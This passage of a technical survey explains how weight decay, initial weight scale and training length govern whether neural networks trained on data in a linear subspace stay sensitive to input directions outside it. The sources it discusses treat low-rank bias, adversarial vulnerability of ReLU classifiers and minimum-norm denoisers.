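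Weight decay does the same to genuine signal. If the target depends on a direction whose variance is far below λ, the factor above removes most of that dependence, and the network behaves almost as if the data had never covered that direction. This is sensible when the weak directions contain only noise, but harmful in problems like Watanabe and colleagues', where the network has to learn from them.

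### From small weights to low rank

In a deep network, weight decay also favours maps of low rank, which respond to few independent input directions. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, start from a known identity. Among all ways to factor a map with singular values θ_1, θ_2, ... into L layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

L Σ_i θ_i^(2/L).

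With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values. With more layers, it rises more steeply near zero, so it penalizes a few large singular values less than many small ones.

A simple case shows how depth changes the effect. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1 and let the target map have a singular value a. If the learned value θ is not zero, it satisfies

θ + λ θ^(2/L - 1) = a.

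With two layers, weight decay subtracts λ from a, so only values below λ become zero. With three or more layers, the equation has no positive solution when a is too small. For λ = 0.001, the smallest value that can survive is 0.001 at depth 2, 0.010 at depth 3 and 0.019 at depth 4. Deeper networks therefore lose more of the weak structure in nearly low-rank data.

Wang and Jacot also show that every stationary point has balanced weights, so every layer has the same rank as the end-to-end map. In Laus and colleagues' problem, this rank cannot exceed s because the off-subspace weight is zero. Full-batch gradient descent needs no further mechanism to remove the extra dimensions.

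Wang and Jacot study matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from the visible ones, assuming that the whole matrix has low rank. For networks of more than two layers, the loss can have several local minima of different ranks that fit the visible entries. Full-batch gradient descent can converge to one whose rank is too high.

Stochastic gradient descent, which here uses one random entry per step, can move from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one. By chance, it may draw entries from only r columns for about 1/(ηλ) steps. Weight decay then shrinks the last layer's weights for the other columns almost to zero, leaving a map of rank about r. The rank cannot rise again, because in a deep network the data contribute only a very small gradient to small singular values, and decay outweighs it. Wang and Jacot prove that, for small enough step sizes, the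 network has a positive probability of jumping to a lower rank and zero probability of jumping back.

The experiments use a two-by-two matrix with 1s on the diagonal, a known small entry ε below it and a missing entry above it. Setting the missing entry to 1/ε gives the matrix rank 1. With ε = 0.25, three layers, step size η = 0.2 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the rank dropped after about 2,000 steps. Reducing the step size and weight decay after the drop gave the correct missing entry, while reducing them earlier did not. With ε = 0.1, the rank did not drop within 5,000 steps in any of the five networks with three layers, but it did in all five with four layers.

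The theorem greatly underestimates how likely these jumps are. In the first experiment 1/(ηλ) is 50 and two of the three visible entries share a column, so the chance of drawing from that column 50 times in a row is (2/3)^50, or about 1.6 × 10^(-9). Wang and Jacot concede that the waiting times implied by their theory can be absurdly long. The result also implies that with enough training the rank falls too low for the network to fit the data. They expect the same for ordinary regression with minibatches, though they do not prove it. If they are right, running stochastic gradient descent with weight decay indefinitely would destroy part of the signal subspace that Laus and colleagues want to recover.

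Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, obtain a more exact description from special initial weights. Every layer starts as ε times an orthogonal matrix. The inputs cover all d directions equally, but the correlation between inputs and targets has rank r, which is less than d/2. Gradient descent then changes each layer only within a subspace of dimension 2r. Outside it, all the singular values of a layer equal the same number ρ. If the network has only r outputs, then in every layer but the last

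ρ(t) = ε(1 - ηλ)^t,

which is the same decay factor as for the frozen block.

The reason for the decay differs slightly when the network has as many outputs as inputs. The data then show that the target does not depend on the remaining directions, and this adds a second force:

ρ(t + 1) = ρ(t)(1 - ηλ - ηρ(t)^(2(L - 1))).

With three layers and ρ = 0.1, the data term is a tenth as strong as weight decay with λ = 0.001, and it weakens further as ρ falls. A deep network that starts with small weights is therefore slow to remove an unneeded direction, even when the data cover it.

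Because the subspaces stay fixed, a much smaller network can follow almost the same path. For three layers with d = 1,000 and r = 5, the part that learns has 300 weights instead of three million. Yaras and colleagues found that such a compressed network reached the solution about ten times sooner. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) presents a 2024 version of the theorem and notes that much other work identifies low rank only at the end of training. Laus and colleagues object that these results depend on orthogonal initial weights and do not guarantee an accurate solution. Their theorem avoids both problems, but it requires a wide network and gives only bounds.

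More recent work extends the link between weight decay and low rank beyond linear networks, although *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes that link as established in idealised settings. In the 2025 version of *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori analyse stationary points instead of following training. They show that the hidden layers of a deep linear network have rank one under an alignment condition, and that the average stable rank falls as λ increases.

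They also find a practical use for having zero weight outside the data subspace. If two networks train on nearly orthogonal sets of inputs, adding their weights layer by layer gives one network that performs about as well on each set as the network trained on it. In linear regression, if w_1 and w_2 are the two trained maps and x comes from the first data set, then (w_1 + w_2)^T x = w_1^T x, because w_2 has no weight outside its own data subspace. Without weight decay, w_2 would keep its random initial weights in the direction of x, and the merged model would add their output to the correct answer.

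## ReLU networks trained on data in a linear subspace

A ReLU network replaces every negative hidden value with zero. With one hidden layer and one output, it computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j^T x + b_j),

where hidden unit j has input weights w_j, an added constant b_j and an output weight v_j. The unit is active at x if w_j^T x + b_j is positive. As in a linear network, the gradient for w_j is a combination of training inputs, now only those at which unit j is active, so P_perp w_j keeps its initial value. He and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of any depth, trained with full batches or minibatches. The first layer must be fully connected.

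The effect of this frozen block is different, however. A linear network has one off-subspace weight for all inputs. In a ReLU network, the slope in off-subspace directions at a point x_0 of the data subspace is

Σ_j v_j P_perp w_j, summed over the units that are active at x_0.

In the two-input example with target x, the network max(0, x + 3y) - max(0, -x + y/2) fits the training data exactly, since y is always zero there. Its slope in the y direction is 3 near (1, 0) and -0.5 near (-1, 0). This slope can also change as y moves away from zero. At (1, -1) both units are inactive and the output is 0, whereas a constant slope of 3 would give -2. At (1, 4) both are active and the output is 12 instead of 13.

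A displacement can even activate a unit that was inactive at every training input. Such a unit receives no gradient, so all of its weights keep their initial values, not just the off-subspace ones.

He and colleagues illustrate the freezing with a classifier that reached 98.14 per cent test accuracy on MNIST. They took the direction in which the images vary least. The variance along this direction is effectively zero at ordinary computer precision, and the largest variance in the data is about 5 × 10^16 times as large. Adding weights along this direction to the first layer changed the output for an image of a 2 only when the researchers also shifted the image in that direction. The demonstration uses one image, but it shows why the size of these weights cannot be inferred from test accuracy.

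### A bound on the variation off the subspace

He and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a trained ReLU network's output changes when its input leaves the subspace. Let y be an off-subspace displacement, and let a_j = w_j^T y be the resulting change in the input to unit j. For one hidden layer, their bound can be written as

∫ (f(x + y) - f(x))^2 dx ≤ h Σ_j v_j^2 [V_j a_j^2 + C |a_j|^3/(3‖P w_j‖)].

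The integral runs over the cube of points in the data subspace whose coordinates lie between -1 and 1. V_j is the volume of the region where unit j is active, and C is the size of the cube's largest flat cross-section. The first term in the brackets covers inputs where the unit is already active, and the second covers the strip of inputs where the displacement activates it.

The printed theorem omits a factor of h, the number of hidden units. This factor is needed because changes in different units can add up. Two identical units produce twice the change of one, and so four times the squared change, but the printed sum only doubles.

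For deeper networks, the bound also contains the squared largest singular values of the later layers. Narrow later layers do not necessarily reduce the variation, because noise-free training does not push them to filter out the frozen block's contribution. The bound depends on the trained weights, so it cannot predict the variation before training. But it suggests that, for small displacements, the squared variation grows with the square of both the displacement and the frozen weights. He and colleagues measured this scaling in networks of several depths, trained on 5,000 samples with three directions on the subspace and two off it.

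### One direction that changes many classifications

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study how the frozen weights affect a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of its output. The network has one hidden layer and no added constants b_j. The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight is set randomly to 1/√h or -1/√h and stays fixed during training. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(-q)), where q is the output multiplied by the correct label, 1 or -1. There can be any number of samples, arranged in any way within the data subspace.

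Suppose that k of the h units are active at a point x_0 of the subspace. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - exp(-(d - s)/16), the off-subspace slope satisfies

‖P_perp ∇f(x_0)‖ ≥ √(k(d - s)/(2hd)).

The proof uses the fact that the frozen weights affect neither training nor which units are active at x_0. The slope is therefore a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√h, whatever the training data. Its typical length is √2 times the lower bound, and the paper also proves an upper bound of twice the lower bound. For d = 784, s = 32 and half the units active, the typical length is 0.69 and the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98. Because the output weights are fixed, training can affect the slope only by changing which units are active, whereas in a deep linear network it can amplify the frozen block.

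A large slope does not prove that a small displacement changes the class, because the active units may change along the way. A second theorem deals with this. It constructs an off-subspace displacement z that reverses the sign of the output and has length

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 |f(x_0)| (h/k') √(d/(d - s)).

Here k' is the number of units active at x_0 whose output weights have the opposite sign to f(x_0). Under the logistic loss, the gradient becomes negligible once the outputs are large. Melamed and colleagues estimate that, after a realistic amount of training, the samples closest to the decision boundary have outputs of at most about log^2 d. For outputs of this size and inputs of length √d, the displacement is much shorter than the input when d is large.

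The direction of z is the same for every input with a positive output:

-Σ_j v_j P_perp w_j, now summed over all units.

For negative outputs, the sign is reversed. Apart from its sign, this is the off-subspace weight that the network would have without the ReLU.

The displacement changes the input to each hidden unit in two ways. Up to a common factor, the unit's own frozen weights contribute about (d - s)/d, while the other units' weights interfere by about √((d - s)h)/d. If there are many more off-subspace directions than hidden units, the first effect dominates in every unit at once. At a point where the network's output is positive, the displacement lowers the input to each unit with a positive output weight, so that unit's contribution can only fall or stay at zero. It raises the input to each unit with a negative output weight. The k' such units that are already active lower the output,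 and any that become active lower it further. The proof's random events involve only the frozen weights, so a single set of initial weights gives a direction that works across the whole subspace.

The theorem requires d - s to be at least 32(h - 1) log(h^2 d), which is very restrictive. With d = 784 and s = 32, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. With 100 hidden units, it needs about 64,000 off-subspace directions. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof.

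A simple calculation supports this view. At any width, the initial slope along the common direction is typically √(k/h) times the length of the full off-subspace gradient, or about 0.71 times when half the units are active. In the example with d = 784, the slope is about 0.49, so an output of 1 would reach zero after a displacement of about 2 if the slope stayed constant. The theorem's bound on this displacement is 46 if a quarter of the units count towards k', which is longer than an input of length 28. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the displacement scales with dimension than for estimating its size.

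### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β, the upper bound on the slope becomes β√(2k(d - s)/h). Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which keeps the slope below 1/√d for any k and s. With d = 784, these weights are about 40 times smaller than the standard ones, and the slope is at most 0.036.

This theorem concerns the slope at points on the subspace, but small frozen weights also limit the effect of larger displacements. The output of a ReLU unit never changes by more than its input does. For any off-subspace displacement z, therefore,

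|f(x_0 + z) - f(x_0)| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖F‖ · ‖z‖,

where v contains the output weights and ‖F‖ is the largest singular value of the frozen block. Newly activated units cannot break this limit. If the block is zero, the network ignores off-subspace input completely.

Weight decay shrinks the frozen block exactly as in a linear network, and Melamed and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the slope shrinks by the same factor.

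The experiments trained all the layers, a case the theorems don't cover. On seven points along a line in the plane, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and default initial weights had a decision boundary close to the data. Dividing the initial weights by three, or using weight decay with λ = 0.005, moved the boundary much farther away in the orthogonal direction. Similar effects appeared with 25 points on a plane in three dimensions and with a five-layer network.

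In a larger test, they reduced only the first layer's initial weights in a three-layer network and attacked 200 randomly chosen points. One data set lay on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST projected onto its first 32 principal components. On both, smaller initial weights made the network harder to fool with off-subspace or unrestricted changes but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, as expected if the frozen block caused the weakness.

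In ReLU regression, He and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the variation off the subspace but raised both the training loss and the test loss. They warn that weight decay could make a classifier less reliable.

The length of training may explain much of this trade-off. The paper's standard run has 10,000 steps, with a step size that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the weight-decay test used the same schedule and the penalty λ‖θ‖^2 as written, where θ contains all the weights, the frozen block would keep about 36 per cent of its initial size at λ = 0.01. Removing it in a run this short takes strong decay, which also distorts the fit. Weaker decay over a longer run could remove it while distorting the fit less.

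The ReLU experiment by Laus and colleagues used the same dimensions as their linear robustness test, but each signal belonged to one of three five-dimensional subspaces. A single linear map generally cannot reconstruct signals from all three, so the network used a ReLU in its last hidden layer. After 100,000 steps, weight decay again made the network more robust to Gaussian noise.

No convergence theorem covers this experiment, but Laus and colleagues' proof that global minimisers have no frozen block still holds, because it changes only the first layer. The three subspaces together span at most 15 of the 100 measurement directions, so noise in at least 85 of them would not affect a global minimiser's output.

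### Denoisers with the smallest weights

*How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* (Zeno, Ongie and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for training inputs that are noisy in every direction. The denoiser has one hidden ReLU layer and a skip connection with a trainable weight matrix. It must map every point in a ball of radius ρ around each clean sample to that sample, and the balls must not overlap. Among the networks that do this, Zeno and colleagues study those with the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding the biases and the skip connection.

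If the clean samples lie in a linear subspace, every such minimum-cost denoiser satisfies

f(x) = P f(P x)

for every input x, including inputs far from the training data. It ignores the off-subspace part of the input, and its output always lies in the subspace.

The paper gives the complete solution for clean samples that lie on a line through the origin. Suppose there are two samples, at positions 0 and 1 on the line, and ρ = 0.1. The denoiser first projects the input onto the line. It then returns 0 for positions up to 0.1 and 1 for positions from 0.9. Between these positions, its output rises with slope 1.25. The denoiser therefore removes all noise orthogonal to the line, but slightly amplifies noise along the line between 0.1 and 0.9.

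The theorem describes minimisers but does not show that gradient descent finds them. In experiments with three clean points in the plane and 100 noisy copies of each, networks trained with weak weight decay closely matched the predicted shapes for triangles. This is encouraging, but 100 copies cover the neighbourhood of each point much better in two dimensions than they would in high dimensions.

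In high dimensions, the assumption about full balls matters more. Zeno and colleagues acknowledge that the number of noisy copies is often much smaller than d. If the noisy inputs leave some directions uncovered, the skip connection receives no gradient in those directions, and it has no weight decay, so its initial weights there would never change. The trained denoiser could then still respond to off-subspace input. Applying weight decay to the skip connection, or starting it at zero, would avoid this.

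### Noise requires more data than in linear networks

He and colleagues measured how the amount of noisy data affects ReLU networks trained without weight decay. In a linear network, the squared variation off the subspace falls as 1/(σ^2 N). For ReLU networks, they fitted the law

squared variation ∝ 1/(σ^2 N^β).

Separate fits of β for networks with two, four and six layers, and for each number of off-subspace directions from one to ten, gave 30 values ranging from 0.33 to 0.46, compared with 1 for linear networks. The average rose slightly with depth, from 0.37 for two layers to 0.43 for six, but β did not clearly depend on the number of off-subspace directions.

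Reducing the squared variation tenfold takes ten times as many samples in a linear network, but about 300 times as many if β is 0.4.

One plausible reason is that a ReLU network can have a different off-subspace slope in each region of the data subspace. Each slope then depends on chance correlations among only the samples in its region, and these average out more slowly than correlations over the whole data set. Unfinished training may also have affected the fitted values. If these runs lasted a fixed number of passes over the data, as the paper's other runs did, networks with larger data sets also trained for more steps. The values of β therefore describe only one kind of training run, and no theorem yet explains them.

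### Long training and the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that frozen weights cannot explain adversarial examples in a fully trained classifier. They use a theorem by Lyu and Li about the logistic loss. Once a classifier fits the data well enough, its weights keep growing, because larger outputs always lower the loss. Under certain smoothness conditions, the direction of the whole weight vector approaches a limit in which every w_j is a combination of training inputs. If those inputs lie in a subspace, then no w_j in the limit has a component outside it.

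Haldar and colleagues describe the orthogonal weights as converging to zero. Strictly, these weights keep their initial values and become negligible only relative to the growing weights. As the other weights grow, the displacement needed to change a classification grows without limit. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' bound, which is proportional to the output |f(x_0)|.

However, this growth is very slow. Under the logistic loss, the outputs grow roughly as log t, so if both layers are trained, the weights and the required displacement grow only as √(log t). At this rate, doubling the displacement that a network needs after 1,000 steps would take about 10^12 steps. The objection is correct in the limit of infinite training, but frozen weights can still matter in any realistic training run. With the squared loss, the weights stop growing once the network fits the data, so the effect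 of the frozen weights is permanent.

Haldar and colleagues propose another cause that persists through long training. In their model, the samples form k clusters. Samples within a cluster vary mainly in s directions, but each cluster has its own random offset in all d directions, with variance τ^2 per coordinate. Because all samples in a cluster share an offset and a label, the offsets help identify the class, and the network learns to use them. The responsible weights are therefore learned rather than frozen. This resembles fitting chance correlations in noisy data, except that there are only k independent offsets, regardless of the number of samples.

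They prove that a trained two-layer ReLU network classifies typical new samples correctly, but that an off-subspace displacement can change the class. Let g = d - s be the dimension gap, and let c be the fraction of clusters that belong to the smaller class. The length of the displacement is at most of order

s/(cτ√(kg)).

For a fixed τ, quadrupling the gap halves this bound. But the paper assumes that τ^2 is at most of order s/d, so the bound on the length levels off as d grows. The bound on the largest change to any single coordinate keeps falling, because the displacement spreads over more coordinates. The paper also assumes that sτ^2 exceeds a threshold, so the theorem does not cover arbitrarily large d at fixed s.

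In simulations with s = 100 and 1,000 samples, increasing d made the networks easier to fool and reduced the share of each unrestricted attack that lay within the subspace. Smaller initial weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly harder to fool, as one would expect if they had learned their sensitivity from the offsets.

The researchers also measured the effect on images. They added grey borders to MNIST images, enlarging them from 28 × 28 to 34 × 34 pixels or more without adding information. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. The argument for frozen weights in a fully connected layer does not directly apply to the constant border pixels, because a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image.

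In another test, ResNet-18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, learned to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Accuracy under attack fell as resolution increased. This result fits the proposed explanation, but changing the resolution also changes how much of an object each convolutional filter covers, so the test does not isolate the effect of the dimension gap.

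Intrinsic dimension also differs from the dimension of the data subspace. For MNIST, the paper's estimates of intrinsic dimension range from 13 to 38, but Melamed and colleagues find that a linear subspace needs 153 dimensions to contain 95 per cent of the variance. The images lie near a curved surface that bends through many more directions than it has dimensions. A change that leaves the surface at one image may still lie in the span of the other images, where the first-layer weights do receive a gradient. The remaining 631 directions still contain 5 per cent of the variance, on average about 80 times less per direction than the first 153. The weights probably change slowly along most of these directions instead of staying frozen. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small orthogonal changes can fool a network trained on a curved surface.
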